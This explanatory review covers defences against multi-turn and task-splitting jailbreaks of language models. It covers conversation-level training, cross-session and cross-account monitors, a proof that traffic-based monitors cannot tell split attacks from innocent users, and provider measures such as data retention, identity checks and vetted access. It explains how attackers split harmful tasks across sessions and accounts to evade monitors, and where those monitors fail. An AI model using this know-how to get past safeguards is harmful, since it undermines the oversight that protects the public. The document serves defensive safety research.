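Here ρ is the share of B that the training examples cover, Δ is how strongly training suppressed harmful text in those examples, ε is how differently the model behaves when the same harmful aim comes in a conversation, and L is any new risk that training introduced. If ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the risk is at most 31% of B. If ε = 1.5, the bound is B, so it guarantees no improvement. A large ε is plausibly why circuit breakers failed against Crescendo.

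On five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the method reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks to 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods. This supports the claim that single-request training can transfer to multi-turn attacks, although more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

### How the tests limit the claims

The model that attacked the first TRACE, Qwen3-32B, reacted to each reply, but it had also produced part of the training data, and all seven attack methods were automated. Against a separate single-prompt attack, the TRACE version of Llama failed on 11.7% of tasks when the attacker had three attempts and on 38.3% when it had ten. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the assessment works might get round it.

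ShallowDefend faced an easier test, because its attacks were fixed scripts that didn't adapt to the model's replies and could refer to answers it never gave. Even so, after training, 25% to 42% of the human-written conversations, taken from the 2024 study of professional red teamers, ended in an unsafe reply. The red teamers had been attacking other defences, and would probably have succeeded more often with half an hour and a view of ShallowDefend's replies.

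All of these methods were tried on fairly small open models, and it is unclear how much they would add to a leading commercial one. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 hold up over many turns, but outsiders can't tell from these statements how much of the result came from training on conversations and how much from other changes.

### What one conversation contains

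Every attack in these tests ends with a request for forbidden content, though a decomposition attack need not include such a request. A model could learn to refuse the detective novel reader's last innocent question because of the earlier ones, but ShallowDefend's training would have to include such conversations. TRACE lists task splitting among its signs of manipulation, but these tests don't measure how well it recognises task splitting when no single request is for forbidden content.

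Training on conversations doesn't help if an attacker asks each question in a separate conversation, because every question is then a first turn. In the attacks on TRACE, the model fully answered 97% of first turns. A provider would probably not want that figure to be much lower, since most people who open with an innocent question aren't planning a harmful follow-up.

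## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

To connect questions from separate conversations, a provider needs a record that outlasts each conversation. The simplest record covers one account. If the detective novel's publisher can see that an account asked about the alibis on Monday, the last train on Wednesday and the library key on Friday, it has the same evidence as if the reader had asked all three questions in one chat.

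### The most suspicious requests from one account

An account's history may be too long for a monitor to read in full. In the 2025 study that measured how much splitting a task helps, Brown and colleagues first tried a rolling window, in which a classifier reads a user's most recent requests, up to a limit of fewer than 100. This worked well when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful, but failed when harmful requests were rarer, because the earlier ones had left the window before the later ones arrived.

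They replaced the window with a buffer. A version of Llama Guard that they trained on attack prompts scores each incoming request, and the monitor keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests from the user's whole history. When the user sends a new request, a language model reads the stored ones, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses all the user's later requests.

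Suppose ten of a user's 400 requests belong to an attack. The last 30 requests will contain fewer than one of the ten on average, while the 30 that Llama Guard scores highest will contain roughly three. The second estimate uses Llama Guard's AUC of 0.76 on single requests after training, and assumes that scores for attack requests and other requests follow bell curves of equal width. A judge that sees three related requests together is much more likely to notice what connects them.

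Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. With the buffer, the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the smaller Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. They attribute the gap to the larger model being better at learning from its context, which fits the buffer's purpose, since the judge has to work out how the requests relate. Mixing more harmless requests into the traffic still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier they tested.

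Requests enter the buffer based on their individual scores, so a question that attackers and ordinary users ask equally often is no more likely to enter than small talk. Heavy users also look more suspicious than light ones. If Llama Guard wrongly gave high scores to 5% of harmless requests, an honest user with 400 requests would collect about 20 high scores, and one with ten requests would probably collect one at most. The judge therefore can't just count suspicious requests, and its mistakes are serious because they cut off the whole account.

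### A checklist of what a user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposed recording what a user has received instead of what the user has asked. Isak and Dressman argue that a user can give any reason for a request, but the answer shows what information the user now has.

Their monitor starts with lists that experts write in advance. Each list names the components, or capabilities, that one kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain, giving a row of ones and zeros vⱼ for session j. The user's inventory is

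V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where ∨ means that a component counts as present if any session supplied it. The monitor flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of any list.

For the detective novel, the list might be the alibis, the train and the key. A reader's first session covers the train (0, 1, 0), the second covers the author's other books (0, 0, 0), the third returns to the train (0, 1, 0), and the fourth covers the key (0, 0, 1). The inventory after all four is (0, 1, 1), or two clues out of three. Harmless and repeated sessions don't change it.

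To check whether the boundary between sessions matters, Isak and Dressman first gave nine commercial models the parts of two harmful tasks in one prompt, in one conversation, or in separate sessions. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. For two of the models, separate sessions made little difference.

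They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, in which the harmless cases came from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. The first detector judged each session alone, and the third was Magnet. The second, a compression detector, resembles the buffer because it keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and judges them together. The false-positive rates in the table are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its other figures if half the scenarios were attacks.

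| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 3.6% |

Using the history added about 30 points of recall. Magnet caught five more of the 168 attacks than the compression detector did, a difference that could be chance. The gap was larger when the researchers tried to defeat the compression detector, whose recall fell from 59% to 43% while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

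All the test attacks aimed at either phishing or an incendiary device, and experts had already broken down both kinds. Magnet can't recognise an attack that is missing from its lists. Its inventory never shrinks, and over several years an honest web developer will ask for many components that a fraudulent website also needs. Adding harmless sessions to the attacks hardly affected Magnet's results, but the tests did not follow honest users over a long period, when a permanent record seems most likely to cause false alarms.

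### Grouping traffic from many accounts

Someone who spreads requests across several accounts leaves only a short history on each, and none of those histories may look suspicious. A year after the buffer study, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) grouped requests by content instead of by account in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

The researchers first built a test attack in which a weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, supervised several agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2. Each agent saw only its own part of a computer security exercise. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone and 36.7% to 40.0% with the agents' help. A standard monitor that read one agent's transcript at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-positive rates. It caught nearly all attacks whose parts were in one conversation.

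Their online monitor adds three steps to the standard one:

1. The standard monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content get similar vectors.
3. The system compares this vector e with the centre cⱼ of each existing cluster of earlier transcripts and finds the closest, j\* = argmaxⱼ ⟨e, cⱼ⟩, where ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ measures similarity. If even that one is too far away, the transcript starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the cluster and shifts its centre slightly.
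4. In a small share of cases, a language model acts as judge. It reads the new request alongside the most suspicious transcripts in related clusters and decides whether to refuse it.

The judge runs when a request looks fairly suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or when a cluster has collected several moderately suspicious transcripts from other accounts. The method relies on the parts of one attack having something in common, such as the target system, even when each part looks like routine engineering.

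Clustering also keeps the computation manageable. If 100,000 earlier transcripts fell into 1,000 clusters, a new request would need 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. Only requests that reach the judge take much longer, and for about 99% of simulated traffic, the delay stayed close to the standard monitor's.

The researchers measured detection by hiding the attacks among harmless transcripts from coding and web-browsing agents. Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused anything.

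| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, and settings that allowed more false alarms, the online monitor reached 85.0% recall while refusing something in 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of them to match that recall. The online monitor also caught attacks sooner. At the slow end, the 99th percentile, 25.4 harmful turns passed before it refused, about 30% fewer than the 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3% recall. However, 25 harmful turns may still be enough to do damage.

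Recall fell as the harmless background grew, and real attackers are surely much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table would mean interrupting 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The background probably contained few people doing security exercises for honest reasons, so the test doesn't show how well clusters would separate attackers from ordinary users who want the same help.

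Six red teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs and exposed one weakness that delayed detection and another that caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which red teamers tried to deceive the judge.

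To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try variations of it under different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions, but more activity within the same conversation helped only at first. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor does not solve the problem, since someone who works hard enough at disguising the parts of a task can still get some of them done.

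### Matching requests without any account data

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider has no reliable information about who sends a request, so their system has to recognise the parts of one attack in a single stream of anonymous traffic.

Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to this, because they group texts by subject. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, three subjects with little in common except the robot. TwinGate therefore trains its own small embedding model on harmful goals that other models have split into parts. For a part i with vector zᵢ, the training minimises

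Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) · Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ],

where P is the set of other parts of the same goal, p runs over P, j runs over everything else in the training batch, and τ is a constant. The fraction is close to 1 when part i lies much nearer to part p than to anything else, so training pulls the parts of each goal together. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, which means that training pushes them away from the harmful groups but never gathers them into groups of their own.

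When a new request arrives, TwinGate first uses a second embedding model, which the researchers left unchanged, to check whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one. If so, the new request gets the same verdict. Otherwise, TwinGate compares the request's vector with those of all earlier requests from any user, and blocks the request if its similarity to the closest match is above a threshold. The first part of an attack always gets through, since there is nothing yet to match it with.

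The researchers tested the system on harmful goals that it had not seen in training. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of them, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. In a smaller test, the system first blocked a request at part 2.65 on average, so the attacker got an average of between one and two answers beforehand. Requiring three matching requests instead of one lowered recall from 77% to 51%. Simulated attackers who adapted to the system succeeded 18% of the time.

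A theorem in the paper limits how many parts of a task can avoid matching one another. If all requests useful for a goal lie within an angle R of a common centre, and two requests match when the angle between them is below r, then at most (2R/r)ᵈ parts can avoid matching, where d is the number of dimensions in which useful requests vary. With R = r, that is 8 parts in three dimensions but more than a million in twenty. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if training confines useful requests to very few dimensions.

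The false-positive rate is much lower than the online monitor's, but it applies to single requests, not whole conversations. At 0.2%, if errors were independent, about 6% of users who sent 30 harmless requests would have at least one blocked. Later requests that closely resemble a wrongly blocked one also get the same verdict. As the stored history grows, a request's closest match can only get closer, so a threshold that suits a test set may block too many harmless requests at a large provider.

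The researchers guarded against one common flaw by having the same three models split both the harmful and the harmless goals, so that the style of splitting would not reveal which goals were harmful. But the harmful goals came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from general collections of instructions, so the test includes few people who, like a toxicologist, ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons.

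Liao and colleagues instead use a similar embedding model to retrieve the stored past requests closest to each new one. A language model then judges the whole group, so a close match is evidence but does not block anyone by itself.

The researchers tested the system on the decomposition data that Chen and colleagues built for their sequential monitor, after rewording the requests so that shared phrases would not reveal which ones belonged together. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, recall rose from 49.5% with one retrieved neighbour to 76.5% with five, and about 91% of the flags were correct. When the researchers gave the judge five parts known to belong to the same task, recall was only slightly higher, at 77.5%. With five neighbours, then, the system missed most of the remaining attacks because the judge failed to recognise the harmful goal even when it had the right parts.

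Retrieval became harder in more realistic traffic. Among 50,000 real chat requests, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when the researchers added requests from other tasks that closely resembled each test request. In the hardest version, the figure was 51.3% to 62.2% for parts of harmful tasks, depending on the embedding model, and 88.0% to 95.7% for parts of harmless ones. Large amounts of unrelated traffic reduced accuracy much less than a few similar requests did. If the retrieved neighbours come from different people with different aims, the judge may wrongly identify a harmful plan, and Liao and colleagues warn that the system could therefore block honest users. They propose using the system to choose cases for review.

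### A person or a pattern

The five designs differ most in what they treat as one suspect:

| Design | Where evidence accumulates | What the system keeps | What triggers a flag or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | One account | Its most suspicious requests | A judge's verdict on the stored requests |
| Magnet | One user ID | A checklist of components | Enough items on one list |
| Online monitor | A cluster of similar transcripts from any account | The most suspicious transcripts | A judge's verdict on the cluster |
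| TwinGate | All traffic | Vectors and past verdicts | One close match |
| Retrieval defence | All traffic | Past requests | A judge's verdict on the nearest neighbours |

The buffer and Magnet collect evidence about a person, so a provider can reasonably act against the account. But both need account linkage, and the next section covers cases without it. They can also mistake many people sharing one account for one person. If a homework-help company didn't supply user IDs, Magnet would combine the answers given to all its pupils into one inventory, and the company would look like a single, highly active attacker.

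The other three collect evidence about a pattern. Suppose the eight members of a book club each ask the detective novel chatbot one or two questions before their meeting. Their questions are on the same subject, arrive in the same week and together point to the murderer. A clustering monitor would detect much the same pattern if one reader had opened eight accounts. Refusing the next question may be reasonable, but the cluster is poor evidence for banning any of the eight.

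A provider could combine both kinds of record, for example by reviewing the history of each account in a suspicious cluster. An account whose whole history is three questions in that cluster would look more suspicious than one that has also discussed novels for two years. None of these studies tested this combination.

### What providers say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their account-level monitoring only in outline and don't publish its recall or false-positive rate. Some of this monitoring analyses groups of conversations. Anthropic describes Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude, as a system that extracts general patterns while leaving out private details. A pattern appears in the results only if it is common enough, and employees can't see the underlying conversations.

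These protections limit what Clio can do against a split attack. It could show that a certain kind of fraud is becoming more common, which would help the company decide what its classifiers should look for. But the minimum size is meant to keep results from revealing anything about individuals or small groups of customers, including a single attacker with a few accounts. Clio-style analysis also happens after the fact. Brown and colleagues (2026) considered regrouping all past transcripts whenever a new request arrived, and found it too slow and expensive for blocking live traffic.

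Investigations of particular accounts fill part of this gap. Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign of 2025 by combining evidence from separate sessions, and then banned the accounts. OpenAI also bans accounts and publishes reports about them. According to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, a news story about one of these reports, OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used it in a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI also described a small set of accounts, probably from China, as a single group, so someone must have connected them, but the news story doesn't explain how.

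Several of the banned users also used other tools, including social media accounts, so OpenAI saw only part of what they did. Published threat reports let other companies look for the same people in their own records. These reports are more useful when they include technical traces, but Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign did not include any.

### Who keeps the record

A monitor cannot link requests once no one has a copy of them. Immediate deletion had been standard for some business customers. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither the customer's prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the safety systems compatible with this arrangement evaluate each interaction individually.

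Anthropic changed its data retention policy when it released Claude Fable 5. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since June 9, 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic does this because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts.

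Automated systems review the stored data. Anthropic employees can't read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when the automated systems flag something. The system records every such access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is subject to a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

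Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Both providers responded with designs that let the customer hold the record. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. A phased release is due to begin in autumn 2026, according to Anthropic's help page *Covered Models*. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time, although the real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement rules still apply.

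OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with the customer holding the encryption keys. OpenAI receives only a limited signal, such as the category and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal. OpenAI announced the system in August 2026, while still testing it with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as an alternative to Anthropic's 30-day rule.

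Both systems assume that the customer is honest. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a dishonest employee, because the bank wants to know about misuse. A flag is less useful if the people who receive it are the ones misusing the model. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage in that case because OpenAI also gets a signal. It is unclear how well either system could connect accounts belonging to different customers, since each customer holds its own data.

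These arrangements are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

Linking a person's conversations reduces their privacy even if nobody misuses the data. A person might ask about a medicine in one chat, a lease in another and a custody hearing in a third. Each question reveals little, but together they may reveal an illness and a divorce. Stored conversations can also be stolen or become subject to legal demands. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased.

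A provider can reduce the privacy risk by storing less. Magnet could in principle delete each conversation after updating its checklist, and TwinGate compares vectors instead of text, although a vector still carries much of a text's meaning. The buffer and the retrieval defence need the requests themselves. But keeping less can also harm the user. If the only record is a flag showing that a user once obtained a component of a weapon, neither the user nor a reviewer can check the conversation to see whether the request was for a chemistry class.

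## What no monitor can see, and what identity checks and access limits add

A provider that keeps every request and knows which account sent it still can't see what people do with the answers. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proved that this limits every monitor, even one with a complete history of the traffic.

### Identical traffic, different outcomes

Suppose three accounts write to the detective novel chatbot in the same week. One asks about the alibis, one about the last train and one about the library key. The accounts may belong to three strangers, none of whom learns who the murderer is, or to a single reader who combines the answers and works out the name.

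The messages, times and account details are the same in both worlds. A monitor bases its decision on those data, so it must treat the third question the same way in both. Refusing turns away a harmless stranger in the first world, while answering helps the attacker in the second. A monitor that decides partly at random is equally likely to refuse in either world.

Sun and colleagues distinguish the accounts that a service can link from an access coalition, meaning whoever can pool the answers. Their proof assumes that the defender has the full history, timing and routing data, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which requests supply a piece of which harmful task. Even then, more analysis can't distinguish a coalition from unrelated users who send the same traffic, because embeddings, classifier scores, summaries and draft answers all come from that traffic, and identical inputs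 give identical results. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as proof of who owns the accounts, can distinguish the two cases.

The proof does not show how often attackers leave no trace. Anthropic connected the sessions of the 2025 espionage campaign, so at least that group left a detectable trace.

### The lowest possible price

A provider that can't tell attackers from ordinary users can still stop an attack by refusing everyone who asks for one of the pieces it needs. To turn away the fewest ordinary users, the provider should refuse the piece they request least. If an attack needs information about both a train and a key, and ten ordinary readers ask about the train while four ask about the key, the chatbot should refuse questions about the key and disappoint four readers. Sun and colleagues worked out how much protection a provider gets if it is willing to refuse fewer requests than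 this.

Adding up the cheapest piece of every harmful task gives D, the number of matching requests that the provider must refuse to stop all the tasks. Let B be the number it is willing to refuse on average. If the attacker asks for each piece once, the lowest attack success rate that any policy can guarantee is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

This is because a refusal is equally likely to fall on any sender of the same request. If d ordinary users ask for a piece, making the attack fail with probability r means refusing at least r × d of them on average. A provider can reach this limit with one weighted coin toss. With probability B/D, it refuses everyone the piece of each task that the fewest ordinary users ask for, and otherwise it refuses nothing. In the novel example D is 4, so a publisher willing to refuse one ordinary reader on average would refuse questions about the key a quarter of the time,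 and the attacker would succeed the other three quarters of the time.

The paper's 91 programming tasks have 11,393 matching requests, and D is 1,998. Refusing 1% of the matching requests makes B about 114, so the attack success rate is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%. Cutting the success rate to 50% would take 999 refusals, or 8.8% of the matching requests, and stopping every task would take 1,998, or 17.5%.

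The formula applies to the task that the policy protects least. A provider that protects only some tasks can stop more of them per refusal, because it can start with the pieces that ordinary users rarely request. In the same data, refusing 2.23% of the matching requests would stop a quarter of the tasks. A monitor working in real time has to refuse more requests, because it has no information about later ones. On a smaller part of the data, a monitor given the exact pieces refused 22.4% of matching requests to stop every task, while a policy given the whole sequence in advance would have refused 17.1%.

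### When ordinary users are recognisable

The 17.5% figure assumes that ordinary users, like the attacker, use accounts the provider has never seen. If most people who ask about the key are instead regular readers with long-standing accounts, the chatbot can refuse the question from new accounts and answer it for accounts it recognises. In Sun and colleagues' data, a rule of this kind stopped every attack while refusing about 0.8% of the matching requests, or about one per task.

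Both figures come from the same harmful tasks and harmless requests. The only difference is whether honest users come back under an identity the provider recognises. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between. The researchers also sorted the harmless requests into accounts at random, in 800 different ways. With refusals held to 1% of matching requests, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten sortings.

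Repeated attempts remove the advantage even in the most favourable arrangement. With refusals still held to 1%, attacks in that arrangement succeed 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% of the time with sixteen.

### Ten policies on the same requests

The researchers then tested ten policies, including versions of several monitors from earlier studies. Each policy was supposed to refuse at most 1% of matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers chose each threshold on separate tasks, so some policies exceeded these limits in the final test. The table shows the results when the attacker asked for each piece once.

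| Policy | Attack success | Matching requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word detector, current request only | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian, current request only | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor, adapted from Chen and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Judge that also reads descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
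| Ledger, adapted from Yang and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Record of known pieces already supplied | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of the pieces, one record for all traffic | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact knowledge of the pieces, one record per account | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show two versions of a policy that no real provider could run, because it uses the researchers' own list of which request supplies which piece. One version keeps a single record for all traffic, so it treats everyone as if they were one user and refuses more than a fifth of the matching requests. The other keeps a separate record for each account and refuses nobody, because no record ever contains a complete set of pieces.

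Of the practical monitors that stayed within the limits, the version of Chen and colleagues' monitor had the lowest attack success rate, 97.64%. No policy within the limits reliably refused the attacker's requests more often than the matching requests. On tasks unlike those used to build the defences, the same monitor let only 2.5% of attacks through, but it refused 64.7% of the matching requests. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight on those tasks, the lowest attack success rate with at most 1% of matching requests refused was 96.3%.

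Some of these comparisons are unfair to the original systems. Because they needed hundreds of thousands of judgements, the researchers ran every language-model judge on a model with only 2 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might recognise more of the pieces. Their version of TwinGate, a system that two of them had helped to build, read only the first 64 tokens of each request, less than 5% of a typical one. A repaired version that read more also blocked nothing within the limits. The rows with exact knowledge matter more, because they show that even perfect recognition of the pieces would not have solved the problem.

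### Why the earlier monitors looked better

Chen and colleagues reported a defence success rate of 93%, but the adapted monitor here stopped about 2% of attacks. In the original test, unlike this one, every request in a sequence came from one user in one conversation, so the monitor did not have to work out which answers would be combined. The harmless sequences also contained different requests from the harmful ones.

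The adapted monitor could still separate requests for pieces of the attacks from unrelated traffic, with an AUC of 0.98. Its AUC fell to 0.53 when it had to separate the attacker's requests from matching ones, after the researchers removed a shared introduction that had given the matching requests away. A test with only unrelated traffic would have made the monitor look nearly perfect. Sun and colleagues accept that earlier defences remain useful where their assumptions hold, mostly within one conversation or account.

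A monitor's effectiveness also depends on how many ordinary users make requests that match the attacker's. On the unfamiliar tasks, the adapted monitor cut the attack success rate to 39.8% within the limits when there was one matching request for each of the attacker's. When there were between eleven and twelve, every policy within the limits left the rate above 99%.

Outsiders don't know the real ratio, and the paper can't supply it because all its tasks are synthetic programming exercises with an unauthorised purpose. Language models wrote the matching requests by putting each of the attacker's requests into a harmless setting. The researchers kept only tasks in which every piece had at least ten matching requests. That choice suits an experiment on hard cases, but it leaves out harmful tasks that a provider could stop easily because hardly anyone else wants one of the pieces. Even with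 no defence in place, splitting produced a working program for only 262 of 491 candidate tasks.

The remaining assumption is that an attacker can always get another account at no cost, and that the provider can't link it to the others. Sun and colleagues list reliable identity, payment, rate limits, restricted tools and sandboxes among the ways to avoid their result, but they tested none of them.

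### Proof of identity

If each person could hold only one verified account, three accounts would mean three people. OpenAI has moved towards this for businesses. According to the consultancy Forrester's note *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, organisations must verify their identity to use OpenAI's latest models, probably with a government photo ID from a permitted country.

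An identity check makes it harder to open a new account and gives the provider evidence that is not in the traffic. But people lend and forge documents. Some of the users in OpenAI's 2025 threat report were applying for jobs under false identities, and a state-sponsored group could presumably get documents that would pass. The check also doesn't detect cooperation. If three friends with genuine passports each ask one question and compare the answers, the provider still sees three separate people. Neither Forrester nor Sun and colleagues measured how much misuse identity checks prevent.

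Identity checks and country limits shut out people without an accepted ID, people in countries not on the list, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as patients or dissidents. Providers can also mistakenly link accounts that belong to different people. Family members who share a computer, for example, could easily look like one person with several accounts. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), reported complaints of sudden bans. One user said that OpenAI had closed his account because of a supposed link to a previously closed account, and had rejected his appeal after about an hour. Nobody has verified these complaints, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many users it banned or how many of the bans were mistakes.

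### Charging for accounts and counting requests

Charging for each account makes splitting a task across accounts more expensive, but usually not by much. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' main set have four pieces on average. At a hypothetical price of 20 dollars an account, using a separate account for each piece would cost 80 dollars, which would hardly stop anyone planning serious harm. A fraud that needed ten thousand accounts would cost 200,000 dollars. Payment therefore does more against misuse that needs many accounts than against a single dangerous project. It also leaves evidence, since the same card may appear on several accounts. However, honest people who can't pay, or have no accepted card, lose the service.

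Rate limits have the same problem. Someone who needs four answers will stay under any limit that ordinary users would tolerate, and even the harmful tasks of Pramod and colleagues have a median of only seven requests. A cap does more against someone producing thousands of fake job applications. In Sun and colleagues' calculation, repeated attempts after a refusal removed the defender's advantage. A cap could also restrict these attempts, but only if the provider can count them per person and not just per account. A low cap would also cut off honest heavy users, such as programmers who run agents all day.

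A provider can count a person's requests without linking them to one another. *STAR* (2026) describes a rate limiter, based on secure hardware, that caps how much each user can send. It proves that an adversary who sees the credentials on two requests has almost no better than an even chance of telling whether they came from the same user. This protects users' privacy but removes the history that the buffer and Magnet need. A provider using such a system would slow attacks without learning anything about who was behind them.

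### Vetted access to stronger help

Vetted access gives identified people help that the provider refuses to everyone else. OpenAI introduced it for security work in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that cyber skills are dual-use, so the risk depends on the user as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

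OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards. Approved defenders got fewer refusals when they analysed malware or tested security fixes, but safeguards still blocked activities like stealing passwords and breaking into other people's systems. A smaller group had access to a model trained to refuse less often, for work such as authorised penetration testing.

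In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available with Red access, 95.0%. Blue access therefore made almost no difference to the most sensitive requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Blue removes the system-level cyber guardrails around the model, so the remaining refusals probably come from the model's own training.

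Vetted users have used the access to find software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cyber agency found four in software used across EU institutions, and Poland's national response team found six in widely used router software. The developers have since fixed all of them. OpenAI chose these examples, and it has not said in any of its announcements about the programme how much misuse the vetting has prevented.

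Sun and colleagues calculated that stopping every task would mean refusing 17.5% of the matching requests, even if the provider refused only the pieces that honest users request least. Vetting could greatly reduce that share, because it makes honest specialists recognisable as recurring users. If vetted accounts made 90% of the matching requests for every piece, the provider could refuse those pieces to everyone else and stop every task by refusing only about 1.75% of the matching requests, provided no attacker had a vetted account. But the programmes relax refusals for approved users and leave the standard safeguards unchanged, while a decomposition attack relies on requests that those safeguards allow. Vetting would hinder such an attack only if the provider also refused more requests from people it hadn't vetted.

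Those people include many with legitimate work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, like those banks carry out, as requirements for individuals. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to use a vetted account. It rejects applicants whose verification shows they are under 18, and doesn't offer the programme in every region. Its support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it. A fault in the company's verification process once led it to remove access from some individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

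Independent researchers also give up more privacy than companies do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI announced that from November 29 it would train its models on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had switched training off. These sessions can contain unfixed security flaws. After complaints, OpenAI promised a way to opt out but did not say how or when it would work. Individuals were also due to lose API access to Blue on November 20. Business customers are not affected by the change in data use and can keep their API access.

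In biology, OpenAI's vetted programmes admit only organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to have a purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must keep its staff to approved uses, have controls against insiders who might abuse the access, and tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. A university can ask a researcher why she wanted an answer and what she did with it. OpenAI can't see this in its traffic, so the institution supplies the kind of outside evidence that the proof shows is needed.

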